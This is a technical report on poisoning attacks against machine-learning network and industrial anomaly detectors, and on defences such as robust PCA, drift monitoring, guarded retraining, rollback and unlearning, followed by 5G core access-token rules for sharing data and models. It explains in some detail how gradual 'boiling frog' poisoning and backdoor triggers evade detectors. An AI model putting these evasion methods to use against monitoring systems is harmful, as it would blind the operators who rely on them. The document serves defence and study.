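Trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of the test floods. In the 2008 tests, the locally informed attacker doubled this rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links. When the attacker added 10%, the detector missed 24% of the floods. On a link that carries an average of 5 gigabits per second, 10% is 500 megabits per second, which a few rented servers could supply.

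Using more principal components didn't help, probably because a detector with more components can use one of them for the attacker's traffic. Changing the threshold doesn't help much either. A lower threshold catches more floods but raises more false alarms, and with moderate amounts of extra traffic, the detector's best tradeoff between the two approached that of random guessing.

The boiling frog attack was even more effective. When the traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. An operator could easily attribute growth at that rate to a popular new service. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same kind of attack, reports that the slow method needs much less extra traffic than a single week of poisoning and takes only moderately longer.

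Nelson compared four schedules, in which the extra traffic grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The 5% and 15% schedules greatly increased missed floods within a few weeks, while the 1% and 2% schedules took many weeks to do the same. The detector rejected a substantial share of the extra traffic only in the first weeks of the 15% schedule. After that, it had been retrained on too much of the attacker's traffic to detect the rest.

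These figures come from one academic network nearly two decades ago and cover poisoning from a single site. Rubinstein and colleagues left poisoning from many sites for later work but expected it to be more powerful.

### The Antidote defence

PCA is easy to poison because variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate the variance. Antidote, the team's defence, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the measurements' distances from their own median.

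Suppose the volumes on a link are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their median is 10, their variance is 2, and their median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker's burst turns the 12 into 60, the variance jumps to 409, but the median and MAD stay the same.

Antidote uses an existing algorithm, PCA-Grid, to find the directions with the largest MAD. In the two-link example, occasional bursts on link B, however large, would no longer change the main direction.

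The defence also needs a new threshold. The original is based on a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of prediction errors, but the errors on Abilene included more large values than a Gaussian would produce. Antidote uses a Laplace distribution, which has longer tails. In a week of 2,016 measurements, about seven would fall more than four standard deviations from the average under a Laplace distribution, compared with about one every eight weeks under a Gaussian. When Nelson combined the original threshold with the PCA-Grid directions, the detector flagged too much normal traffic to be usable.

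On clean data, Antidote performed almost as well as the original detector. When the attacker added 10% to the traffic, the balance between missed floods and false alarms got much worse for the original detector but only slightly worse for Antidote. Antidote did better for nearly all of the 144 flows between sites.

Antidote also held up better against the boiling frog attack. Under the 5% and 15% schedules, its miss rate peaked after a few weeks and then declined, because by then the detector was rejecting most of the extra traffic. The 1% and 2% schedules still raised the miss rate gradually, though it seemed to level off eventually. Antidote therefore slows and weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it.

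The MAD resists large changes to a minority of measurements, but an attacker who alters more than half of them can move it as far as they like. The study's three attacks were designed to increase variance, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who knows that the detector uses the MAD and adapts to it.

### Intrusion detectors with labels

The PCA detector uses no labels, but the operator's traffic model learns from records that analysts have labelled. In *BEBP*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) attacked detectors that also learn from labels: naive Bayes, logistic regression and four versions of the support vector machine. None of these is a neural network, and all of them draw a boundary between normal and malicious examples.

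The attack starts with normal examples at the outer edge of the normal group. It moves each example outwards in small steps until the example is close to the model's decision boundary, and moves it back if it crosses. The resulting points are almost malicious, but the current model still classifies them as normal. Once they enter the training data, retraining moves the boundary outwards to include them. The next round starts from the new boundary.

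Leaving flagged points out of retraining would not help against this attack, because it uses only points that the detector doesn't flag. The attacker knows the training data and can see how the model classifies each point, but can't change existing examples or their labels.

Li and colleagues ran 15 rounds on three public intrusion datasets. The table shows the accuracy of four detectors on traffic that Kyoto University collected in August 2009.

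| Detector | Before the attack | After 5 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 64.8% | 57.0% |
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 93.4% | 54.2% |
| Support vector machine, linear | 98.9% | 93.0% | 53.8% |
| Support vector machine, radial | 98.2% | 90.7% | 53.6% |

The attack was gradual but used a lot of poison. The team set the ratio of poisoned examples to training data at 7%. If each round added that much, the poisoned examples would outnumber the original ones by the fifteenth round. The attack also produces lists of feature values, not packets, and some of these lists may not match any connection a computer could make.

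A fixed test set would expose this attack fairly early, since even the most resistant detector in the table lost about five percentage points in the first five rounds. The attack on Abilene is harder to notice because it targets one flow. If a detector stopped catching floods on one of the 144 flows and was otherwise unaffected, its average detection rate would fall by at most 0.7 percentage points. An operator should therefore test each important flow separately.

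### Neural detectors in a water plant

In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reached a more reassuring conclusion about neural networks. They tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. When trained on normal data, it reconstructs such data well, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

The data came from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore, where 51 sensors and actuators (such as pumps and valves) recorded seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. In a typical attack, a water-level sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the controller keeps filling it until it overflows. The attacker controls this sensor and has full knowledge of the detector. Before the attack, they feed the detector false readings that gradually approach those of the attack. As in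 the Abilene study, the detector was not retrained on data that raised an alarm.

Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways to choose the false readings. Interpolation moves from normal readings towards the attack in the largest steps that raise no alarm, and retrains the detector after each step. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through training to calculate which small change to the false readings would most reduce the detector's error on the planned attack.

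On artificial wave signals, both methods worked only for moderate attacks. The largest successful attacks needed more poisoned samples than the original training set contained, and the number needed grew almost in proportion to the size of that set.

The team could not hide any of the ten recorded attacks on the plant at full strength, but it could hide four after weakening them. Giving the detector two more related sensors defeated three of these four, and lowering the alarm threshold defeated the last.

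Kravchik and Shabtai suggest two reasons for this resilience. Physical laws connect the measurements, so a false water level does not match the flow into the tank. The network was also small, which made it hard to change its response to the attack without affecting its response to normal data.

### The follow-up study

A second study of the same plant, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), gave a different result. It simulated seven attacks and tested detectors that examined sequences of 2, 10, 20 or 30 measurements at a time. Interpolation hid six of the attacks at every sequence length, with between 1 and 39 poisoned samples. It hid the seventh only from the detector that examined two measurements at a time.

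Both studies excluded alarms, so that can't explain the difference. The attacks are a more likely explanation. Most of the recorded attacks in the first study pushed a reading far beyond anything in the training data, while the simulated attacks in the second shifted a reading by no more than the width of its normal range. The retraining method may also have mattered. The first study added poisoned samples to the existing training data, while the second updated the already trained model with the poisoned samples and the latest part of the old data. Neither study tested these differences separately.

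The follow-up still found some natural resistance to poisoning. Many attacks on artificial signals needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. An attacker with unlimited time could get the detector to accept almost any attack, but a long campaign gives people more chances to notice, and normal drift may undo its effects.

Kravchik and colleagues also tested three countermeasures:

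- Lowering the alarm threshold made the attacker use more poisoned samples and stopped some attacks completely. On the plant's data, the threshold could go from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- Longer sequences usually had a similar effect. They reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by only 2% to 4%.
- Two detectors with different sequence lengths worked better together than either did alone. To hide one attack on an artificial signal, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against the first detector, 5 against the second and 62 against both.

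### Why the results differ

| Study | Detector | What the attacker controls | Treatment of alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | PCA | Extra traffic from one site | Excluded from retraining | Half of floods missed after three weeks |
| Li and colleagues | Six simple classifiers | New training examples | Poison chosen to raise none | Accuracy close to 50% on the Kyoto data |
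| Kravchik and Shabtai | Autoencoder | One sensor | Excluded from retraining | Four of ten attacks hidden, all weakened |
| Kravchik and colleagues | Autoencoder | One sensor | Excluded from retraining | Six of seven attacks hidden at every length |

The studies measured success differently, so we can't use their results to rank the detectors. But they show that excluding data that triggers alarms from retraining is not enough. This rule limits how far the attacker can go in one round, but each successful round moves the limit.

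The attack also takes more points when the detector keeps more of its old data. For example, a simple detector might accept any point within a distance of 1 from the average of its 1,000 training points. An attacker who wants to move that average by 3 sends points just inside the limit. If the detector keeps all its old data, each new point moves the average less than the one before, and the attacker needs about 19,000 points. If each new point replaces the oldest one, the attacker needs only about 1,700. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives mathematical limits on attacks against detectors of this type. However, a detector that keeps old data longer adapts more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

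The backbone operator can't rely on the physical consistency between sensor readings that may have protected the water plant. A false reading there conflicts with the other sensors, but an attacker on the backbone sends real packets. Every router on the route counts them correctly, so the extra traffic is consistent with all the other measurements.

Neural networks that analyze network traffic can also be vulnerable. Ariffin and colleagues planted a backdoor in an intrusion detector, but they did it by altering stored training examples directly, which is easier than influencing those examples from outside by sending traffic.

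To poison the operator's labelled model, the attacker also has to get the extra traffic labelled as normal. A slow increase makes this more likely, because an analyst who compares this month's traffic with last month's will see only a small change. Comparing this month's traffic with traffic from a year ago would make the change easier to see. The operator retrains every month, so an attack that needs three rounds would take about three months instead of three weeks. This gives analysts more time to notice the attack, but also gives the attacker more time to blend the extra traffic in with ordinary growth.

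## Monitoring, automatic retraining and rollback

Each month, the operator logs and measures what the live model does, decides whether to retrain, builds a dataset, trains a candidate, compares it with the live model, releases it and monitors it. Poisoned traffic has to pass through this loop every time, so the operator has several chances to catch a gradual attack. *When to Retrain* (2026) calls retraining at regular intervals the de facto industrial standard and notes that the old model stays in service until the new one is ready.

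### Logs and query limits

Ericsson recommends dashboards that show the model's performance, usage statistics, request details, and errors in inputs and outputs. For each alarm, the traffic model's log should include the time, router, model version, score, automatic response, and the analyst's later verdict. The operator should also keep a random sample of records that raised no alarm, because analysts have to look there for floods that a poisoned model missed.

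The team can count the records from each router immediately, but it may not learn for weeks that the model missed an attack. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a retraining procedure that accounts for this delay. The procedure checks inputs using the newest data but calculates accuracy using only records whose correct labels have arrived. If an operator ignores the delay, undiscovered attacks count as normal traffic and the model seems more accurate than it is.

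Logs need the same protection as training data because retraining uses them. An intruder who changes a logged verdict from "attack" to "normal" poisons the next training dataset without altering any flow records.

If developers let outsiders query a model through an interface, ETSI requires controls against attacks through it. Its example is a rate limit, which slows reverse engineering and attempts to poison a model rapidly. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, an attacker who needs a million answers to copy a model would take almost three years with one account but ten days with 100. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview based on his work on Google's defences, Bursztein (2018) says that rate limits have helped create a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses.

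The operator can limit how many of one customer's records enter the backbone detector's training set. The detector reads a stream of records and has no users to limit, and the operator can hardly restrict the packets its customers pay to send.

### Measuring drift

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a feature's distribution has moved from a reference period. The team sorts the feature's values into bins and calculates

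PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is bin i's share of the records in the reference period and cᵢ is its current share. If the shares haven't changed, the index is zero. A change in either direction makes it positive. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. An empty bin makes the formula unusable, so teams usually merge it with a neighbour.

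Here is a small case for the length of connections on one route.

| Length of connection | Reference week | Current week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| 1 to 60 seconds | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 60 seconds | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |

The total is about 0.14, a moderate change that somebody should investigate. The cause could be a popular new video service, or an attacker using hijacked devices to hold thousands of connections open so that the next model accepts long connections as normal. The index would be 0.14 in either case because the formula uses only the shares, not who sent the traffic or why.

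An attacker can also wait until the incoming traffic genuinely changes and then add poisoned records to it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that such records look useful for training because they seem to belong to a new pattern.

Poisoning that changes only the labels leaves the distribution of every feature unchanged, so the index stays at zero. Monitoring the model's errors instead of its inputs may not help much either. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of connected devices, used one such method, found no clear overlap between its drift alarms and the records with changed labels, and warned against treating drift as proof of poisoning.

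### Changes that a drift detector misses

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as this week and last week. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proved that common versions of this method have blind spots. If a pattern repeats exactly once per window, any two neighbouring windows have the same overall distribution, so the detector finds no difference. In tests, a detector that compared neighbouring windows of 100 data points missed such a pattern, but one with a fixed reference window of 150 points found it.

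The blind spot can be useful for ignoring normal cycles. Hinder and colleagues also looked for a leak in a water network, where demand rises and falls every day and every week. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows. A telecom operator would probably choose one-week windows for the same reason. An attacker whose traffic repeats every week would then cause a difference only in the week the traffic starts, and could keep that difference small by starting gradually. Running several detectors with different window lengths narrows the blind spot, since the attacker has to evade all of them.

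### Attacks on drift-triggered retraining

Some systems retrain their models whenever a detector reports drift. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that these systems may retrain a model from scratch or replace the parts that perform badly. Retraining in response to drift gives outsiders some control over the pipeline, because anyone who can change the traffic enough can trigger it.

A fixed schedule avoids this problem, though an attacker may learn the dates. It may not reduce accuracy much. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found roughly comparable results for retraining at regular intervals and retraining only after drift. If the same is true of network traffic, the operator can keep its monthly schedule and use drift alarms to start an investigation.

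Drift detectors can also select data for retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware classifier whose drift detector selects the files that differ most from the training data. Analysts label these files, and the next model trains on them. This makes good use of the analysts' time, but an attacker can get files selected by making them unusual.

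The attacker in the study added a trigger, a fixed set of changes, to harmless files. Analysts correctly labelled these files as harmless, so the retrained classifier could learn to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker then added the same trigger to malware. In one test on Android apps, a trigger that changed up to 50 features let malware evade the original classifier about 72% of the time, and about 87% of the time after retraining with 4,000 poisoned apps. Much larger triggers worked about 95% of the time or more without poisoning, so poisoning could increase their success rate only slightly.

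The malware also had to stay out of the group of most unusual files, which analysts would inspect. Adding more poisoned files sometimes made this harder. Some of the detectors used an autoencoder, which had to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them. This moved files with the trigger further from the normal group, so analysts were more likely to see them.

Yang and colleagues assumed that every file added for retraining came from the attacker, which makes the attack look easier than it usually would be. The study still gives operators a reason to include a random sample of ordinary records in each dataset, so that unusual traffic doesn't dominate it.

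### A guarded retraining procedure

The operator could retrain on October's records as follows:

1. **Authenticate the trigger.** The scheduler or a named analyst signs the request, and the pipeline ignores unsigned ones.
2. **Freeze the data.** The pipeline saves the records as a numbered snapshot with a digest.
3. **Wait.** The snapshot stays in quarantine for four weeks while analysts investigate alarms and customers report attacks that the model missed.
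4. **Limit each source's share.** The pipeline takes no more than a set number of normal records from any one customer.
5. **Check integrity.** It verifies the digest, the routers' certificates and the record formats, and compares the traffic on each route with last month's and with a fixed reference period.
6. **Train and evaluate in isolation.** The machines have no connection to the live system, and the training account can't change the test data or the scores.
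7. **Compare the models.** The candidate and the live model score the same recent traffic, and both take a fixed test that the operator trusts.
8. **Run a trial.** The candidate handles a small share of live traffic.
9. **Approve.** A named person reviews the results and signs the model.
10. **Release.** The operator installs the candidate region by region and keeps the old version ready.

Several of these steps resemble advice from Bursztein, who had seen attacks on Google's email filter. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He recommends limiting each user's influence on the training data, comparing each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring the new one to pass a test on a "golden" dataset of selected attacks and normal content. He doesn't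 report how much each measure helped.

The waiting period delays retraining on new attacks, and detection can get worse in the meantime. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) simulated this problem. When three unfamiliar kinds of attack appeared, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.465. Retraining on old and new data together raised the score to 0.811 on later traffic that contained all six kinds of attack. The operator can reduce the delay by applying it only to records labelled as normal, since an attacker who wants floods to pass needs their records to carry that label. Confirmed examples of new attacks can go straight into the next dataset.

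The limit on each source should be low enough that an attacker who controls many sources can still supply only a small share of the dataset. If one customer can supply 0.1% of ten million records, 1,000 customers with hijacked devices can fill the whole dataset. If the limit is 100 records, the same 1,000 customers can supply at most 1%. But a bank with a million legitimate connections can also supply only 100 records, so the model may raise more false alarms about it. The operator could set higher limits for large customers it has verified. It should count records by the link through which traffic enters the network, because senders can forge their addresses.

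*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) gives another reason for such limits. Most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, which may be false when a model learns from one batch at a time. An attacker who could never control much of a year's traffic might still control much of the traffic on one quiet route for a month.

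### A reference that does not move

Comparing each batch only with the previous one won't stop a patient attacker. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a defence that checks each new task against earlier ones. The defence's guarantee applies when the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks, so it doesn't cover an attacker who poisons every batch.

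Suppose traffic on one route grows by 5% a week, as in one of the attacks on Abilene, and the operator investigates any change above 10%.

| Week | Traffic | Change from the week before | Change from week 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 110.25 | 5% | 10.25% |
| 4 | 121.6 | 5% | 21.6% |
| 12 | 179.6 | 5% | 79.6% |

The week-on-week check never raises an alarm, even after a year, when traffic is more than 12 times its original volume. Comparing each week with the starting week raises an alarm in week two.

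The population stability index has the same weakness, even more severely. If the change in connection lengths happens in five equal weekly steps, comparing each week with the one before gives an index of about 0.005 or 0.006. The five values add up to less than 0.03, while comparing the first and last weeks directly gives 0.14. For small changes, the index is roughly proportional to the square of the change, so splitting a change into five equal parts makes each value about 25 times smaller.

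Model tests need a fixed reference too. Suppose the live model catches 97 of 100 known floods and the release rule allows each candidate to miss one more than its predecessor. After 12 releases, the live model could catch only 85, even though every release followed the rule. With a fixed minimum of 95, the third of these candidates would fail. The operator should store the test set where neither the training pipeline nor its staff can edit it.

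A fixed reference also blocks legitimate changes. If traffic on the route grows by 25% a year, it exceeds the 10% limit in week 23 and triggers the same alarm every week after that. Analysts would soon learn to ignore it. A fixed test set also becomes outdated as attackers invent new kinds of flood and customers adopt new services.

The operator therefore has to renew its references, and an attacker can exploit this. If it renews the traffic reference every time growth approaches 10%, four renewals allow an increase of about 46%. To prevent this, the operator can keep all the old references and compare each proposed one with the first. Before approving a new reference, two people should look for an explanation outside the traffic data, such as new customers, extra capacity sold on the route or a service launch that a content company confirms. Adding new examples to the test set is safer than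 replacing old ones. Removing an example should require a written reason, because an insider could delete the floods that a poisoned model misses.

Updating a baseline automatically is riskier. In Sadeghian and colleagues' procedure, the baseline for input checks updates itself using only records that pass those checks, which stops obviously corrupted data from shifting it. But a boiling frog attacker sends traffic that passes the checks, so each update can still move the baseline a little.

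### Trials and gradual release

In a shadow trial, the candidate scores live traffic but its alarms have no effect, so it can't cut off any customers. In a canary trial, its alarms trigger real responses for a small share of traffic, which also tests the systems that block or reroute traffic. The operator can run a shadow trial first and then a canary trial in one region.

Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects websites, described what can happen without a gradual release. Its machine-learning bot detector depends on a file that lists the traits it should examine. The company rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a database change filled the file with duplicates. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and websites around the world began showing errors.

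Servers with older software stayed up but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots automatically would have blocked many real people. No attacker was involved, though the engineers first suspected a denial-of-service attack. Only part of the database had changed, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed.

In a follow-up, Cloudflare (2026) reported that it now releases most changes of this kind gradually, monitors the effects and reverses harmful changes automatically. A server that can't read a new file keeps using the last one that worked. Telecom operators seem to have published no comparable account of a failed or poisoned retraining.

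Gradual release works best against faults that appear quickly. It probably won't reveal a backdoor, because the attacker can avoid sending the trigger until the model is live everywhere. An attacker could also abuse automatic rollback by sending chaff during the trial, so that a better model appears to raise too many false alarms and the operator keeps the weaker one.

*AI/ML Frameworks for smart networks and services*, a white paper from the European research partnership SNS JU, suggests testing decisions in a digital twin (a detailed simulation of the network) before applying them. The operator could replay old floods in the simulation and see which customers the automatic response would disconnect. This avoids experimenting on real customers, but the simulation may leave out whatever a new attack exploits.

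### What the guards cost

Sadeghian and colleagues provide some of the few measurements of these controls. Their procedure retrains a model only if a detector has reported drift, enough labels have arrived, and the live model's accuracy has clearly fallen. The new model first handles 20% of the inputs. If it does well enough, it handles all of them while the old model runs in the background. If the new model performs clearly worse, the procedure restores the old one.

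The evaluation covered 13 data streams, such as electricity prices and insect sensor readings. A policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for each retraining equalled one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the score on 11 streams. The trial delayed good models and rejected some that would have helped. The full procedure outscored all three simpler policies (retraining on a schedule, retraining after every drift alarm and never retraining) on only four streams, and only once the penalty for each retraining reached 41 to 237 wrong predictions, depending on the stream.

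The procedure also did poorly against subtly corrupted data, which the team had designed to evade the procedure's input checks. The checks caught 0.5% of this data, compared with 99.9% of obviously corrupted data. After the corruption began, the procedure rejected at least one new model in 22 of 30 runs, but it still scored worse than simple scheduled retraining.

These results are a warning that guards can do more harm than good when retraining takes few resources and nobody is attacking. They don't settle the question for the traffic model, because the corruption in the tests came from simulated faults rather than an attacker who adapts, and the score treated all errors as equal. For the operator, one missed flood could be worse than thousands of small errors, and a poisoned model could miss every flood of a certain kind.

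### Recovering from a poisoned model

Suppose the operator discovers in November that poisoned traffic in September's records taught the live model to ignore one kind of flood. The operator restores the August model and the detector works again, but on 1 December the pipeline automatically retrains on recent records. If the attacker has kept sending the same traffic, the new model learns to ignore the flood again.

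Poisoned data can affect a model again even after the attacker stops. Ariffin and colleagues point out that if a detector reuses stored examples, one changed label among them affects every later update. The drift reference, alarm threshold and test set may also draw on September's traffic, and restoring the model doesn't change them or the stored examples.

A fuller recovery has five steps:

1. **Stop retraining and automatic releases.** Otherwise the pipeline may replace the restored model. Cloudflare's engineers stopped producing new files before they sent out a good one, since the next bad file could have been only five minutes away.
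2. **Restore a known good state.** This means the data, settings, references and model together, with the old model reissued under a new version number.
3. **Find and remove the bad data.** As with the poisoned March snapshot, analysts trace it through the version records. They also search any store of old examples.
4. **Retrain from a clean starting point.** The team uses weights from before the poisoning or starts from scratch, and the result goes through all the usual tests.
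5. **Restart the loop.** Before doing so, the team changes whichever check failed, for example by lowering the limit on each source's share.

The second step requires a known good state. A slow attack has no obvious start date, so the team may have to choose a version from well before the earliest suspicious traffic. That version won't detect newer attacks, and analysts may need to write rules to block them until its replacement is ready.

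It helps to practise with drills. Cloudflare held one with more than 200 staff in April 2026, mainly to test emergency access to its own tools. For its own drill, the traffic team could plant harmless test records in a copy of the pipeline and measure how long it takes to find every dataset and model that used them.

### What machine unlearning can do

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This would be useful after a poisoning attack, especially for large models that take weeks to train.

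The methods work in some tests. *MUBox* (2025) evaluated several on image classifiers with changed labels or backdoors. One method, which pushes many weights towards zero, best balanced removing the unwanted data's influence with keeping the model useful. Another preserved accuracy when removing 2,500 records but not 5,000. The tests assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poisoned records, which is usually the hardest part.

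*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods degrade rapidly when the owner has found less than 80% of the manipulated data. Retraining from scratch has a similar problem, since undetected poison stays in the dataset.

Even with a complete list of poisoned records, unlearning may not undo the poisoning. *Position* (2026) cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which every record chosen for removal was poisoned. Across several attacks and kinds of model, the unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour the poison had caused.

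*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that doesn't need the original training data. It uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption to estimate how the poison changed the model's weights, then subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated backdoor attacks with little damage to the model's usefulness. The operator could attempt something similar if it had captured the attacker's traffic, but would need to know what kind of corruption to look for.

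Attackers can exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack that hides a weak signal in the training data and then asks the owner to remove ordinary, unpoisoned records whose removal activates a backdoor. An attacker could present this as a routine request, since privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. A model should therefore go through the release gate after unlearning, like any other candidate.

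The backbone classifier takes little compute to retrain, so its operator has no strong reason to use unlearning. The operator would do better to focus on finding the poisoned records, which both retraining and unlearning require.

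## How 5G core networks authorise the sharing of data and models

The operator designed the backbone pipeline and controls every machine in it. It has less control over the pipeline in its 5G core, the part of a mobile network that registers phones, sets up their data connections and keeps subscriber records. Three different vendors may supply the software that trains a model there, the software that uses the model, and the store between them. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the partnership of standards bodies behind 5G, writes the rules on who may read which data and models. The main rules are in Annex X of *TS 33.501* (2026), the security specification for 5G.

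A 5G core consists of network functions, which are programs that request services from one another over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Six parts of the core are relevant to authorising the sharing of data and models.

| Part | Full name | Job |
|---|---|---|
| NWDAF | Network Data Analytics Function | Collects data, trains models and runs them |
| MTLF | Model Training Logical Function | The part of an NWDAF that trains models |
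| AnLF | Analytics Logical Function | The part of an NWDAF that runs models and delivers the results |
| ADRF | Analytical Data Repository Function | Stores collected data and trained models |
| DCCF | Data Collection Coordination Function | Fetches data from other functions for whoever needs it |
| NRF | Network Repository Function | Lists the functions in the network and issues access tokens |

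An NWDAF can contain a training function (MTLF), an inference function (AnLF) or both. Below, "the repository" means the ADRF and "the coordinator" means the DCCF.

### What the models predict

3GPP's *4.5 Nnwdaf_MLModelProvision Service* lists analytics that include network function load, congestion, service quality, device movement and abnormal behaviour. Models of abnormal behaviour most resemble the backbone detector, and other functions can act on their results automatically. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) describes a prototype in which the function that manages data sessions ends the sessions of any device the NWDAF reports as abnormal, so a false alarm would disconnect a customer.

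An inference function asks a training function for a model for one type of analytics. Under 3GPP's *6.2A Procedure for ML Model Provisioning*, it can specify an area, a group of devices, a period and a level of accuracy. The training function decides whether it can use an existing model as it is or needs to train it further. For further training, it can collect new data from other network functions, from apps on users' devices or from the network's management system. It replies with the address of the model file and notifies subscribers when a retrained version is ready.

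A request for a model can therefore trigger retraining. The requester must prove that it is authorised to receive the model, but this does not show that the newest data is fit to train on. An operator that quarantines new backbone records for four weeks should apply the same delay to the data used for this retraining, or a request could bypass the quarantine.

### How access tokens work

A network function registers with the NRF under an identity that its certificate confirms. To use another function's service, it requests an access token for that service from the NRF. The NRF checks the request against the permissions that the providing function registered. If they match, it signs a token that specifies the requester, the intended provider, the service and the expiry time. The provider checks the signature and these details before it responds.

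In *Cross-Service Token*, Chen, Preatoni and colleagues (2025) tested how well free5GC, an open-source 5G core, enforces these rules. They obtained a token for the store of subscriber data and presented it to the NRF's directory service, which should have rejected it but instead returned details of the session management function. The code checked which service the token covered, but when that check failed, it returned the result of an earlier step that had succeeded. All of free5GC's functions shared this code, so a token for any service worked for every other one.

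An automated search then found seven more bugs, six of which could crash a function. The developers have fixed the token flaw and all but one of the others. Commercial cores may not have the same bugs, and the ten functions Chen's team tested did not include an NWDAF. But the attack requires only one compromised function with a valid token. Some operators, including Telefónica Germany, have moved parts of their core to public clouds, where intruders have more ways to reach a function from inside. Chen and colleagues also cite two mathematical analyses that found design flaws in the access rules, and fixing the code would not remove those flaws.

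### Collecting data through a coordinator

Several NWDAFs may need the same records, so the coordinator can fetch them once and pass them on. The coordinator therefore needs access to many kinds of data. If providers checked only the coordinator's identity, a function could get records it has no right to by requesting them through the coordinator.

3GPP's solution is to make the coordinator prove both its own identity and the requester's. Suppose an NWDAF wants records of device movements from the function that tracks devices:

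1. The NWDAF gets a token from the NRF that lets it use the coordinator.
2. It sends the coordinator this token and a signed statement of its own identity, called a client credentials assertion.
3. The coordinator checks the token and works out which function has the records.
4. It asks the NRF for a second token, giving its own identity, the NWDAF's identity and the NWDAF's signed statement.
5. The NRF authenticates both. It checks that each of them may have the records and that the coordinator may request them for the NWDAF.
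6. The NRF issues a token with the coordinator as its subject and the NWDAF in an additional field.
7. The coordinator sends this token and the signed statement to the tracking function, which checks that both name the same NWDAF.
8. The tracking function sends the records to the coordinator, which forwards them.

If another NWDAF later requests records that the coordinator is already collecting, the provider must approve that NWDAF too. The coordinator can also deliver the records through a separate messaging system, but it needs another token to configure that system. 3GPP requires that records sent this way be protected against being read, changed or replayed in transit.

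An earlier draft of the procedure, in 3GPP's *Security aspects of enablers for Network Automation for 5G* (2023), reversed the two identities, making the NWDAF the token's subject and putting the coordinator in the additional field. A product built from that draft could look for the requester in the wrong field. An operator that mixes products of different ages should test whether they refuse an unauthorised NWDAF.

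The procedure is weaker still when the NRF is built to Release 16, a set of 3GPP specifications that predates these rules. Such an NRF checks only the coordinator and leaves the NWDAF out of the token. The coordinator alone must then decide whether the NWDAF may have the records, so an intruder who controls the coordinator can obtain anything the coordinator can access.

Where the law or the operator's policy requires customers' consent, the core stores each customer's decision and the purpose it covers. If a customer withdraws consent, the functions that process the data must stop collecting and using it. They may delete the existing records, quarantine them or keep them for a time, depending on local rules. The consent provisions contain nothing about models already trained on those records, so the operator has to decide whether to retrain them.

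### Limits for roaming partners

When customers travel abroad, the operators of their home network and the network they visit may want to exchange data or analytics. 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023), which examined the threats that several of these rules address, warns that such exchanges could leak sensitive data or reveal how a partner's network works.

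All such requests go to one NWDAF at the edge of the network that holds the data. The operator can give this NWDAF a list of the analytics each partner may have, or it can give the list to its NRF, which issues tokens that specify the permitted types. A partner whose token covers network congestion can't use it to request device movements.

The NWDAF at the edge also has to apply the operator's policy for that partner by removing, generalising or anonymising parts of the answer. 3GPP doesn't specify how. If a partner asks where its customers are, the operator could report the number in each town or city instead of the number near each base station. But if only two are in a small town, even a count may reveal who they are. A minimum group size of, say, 20 would prevent the most obvious cases. The 2023 study notes that data from several networks may also be useless in combination if each network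 has processed its data differently.

### Who may join federated learning

Several training functions can build a shared model by federated learning. According to the 2023 3GPP study, an unauthorised central server could use up a participant's computing power and infer details of its data from the model the participant sends back. An unauthorised participant could damage the shared model or leak it.

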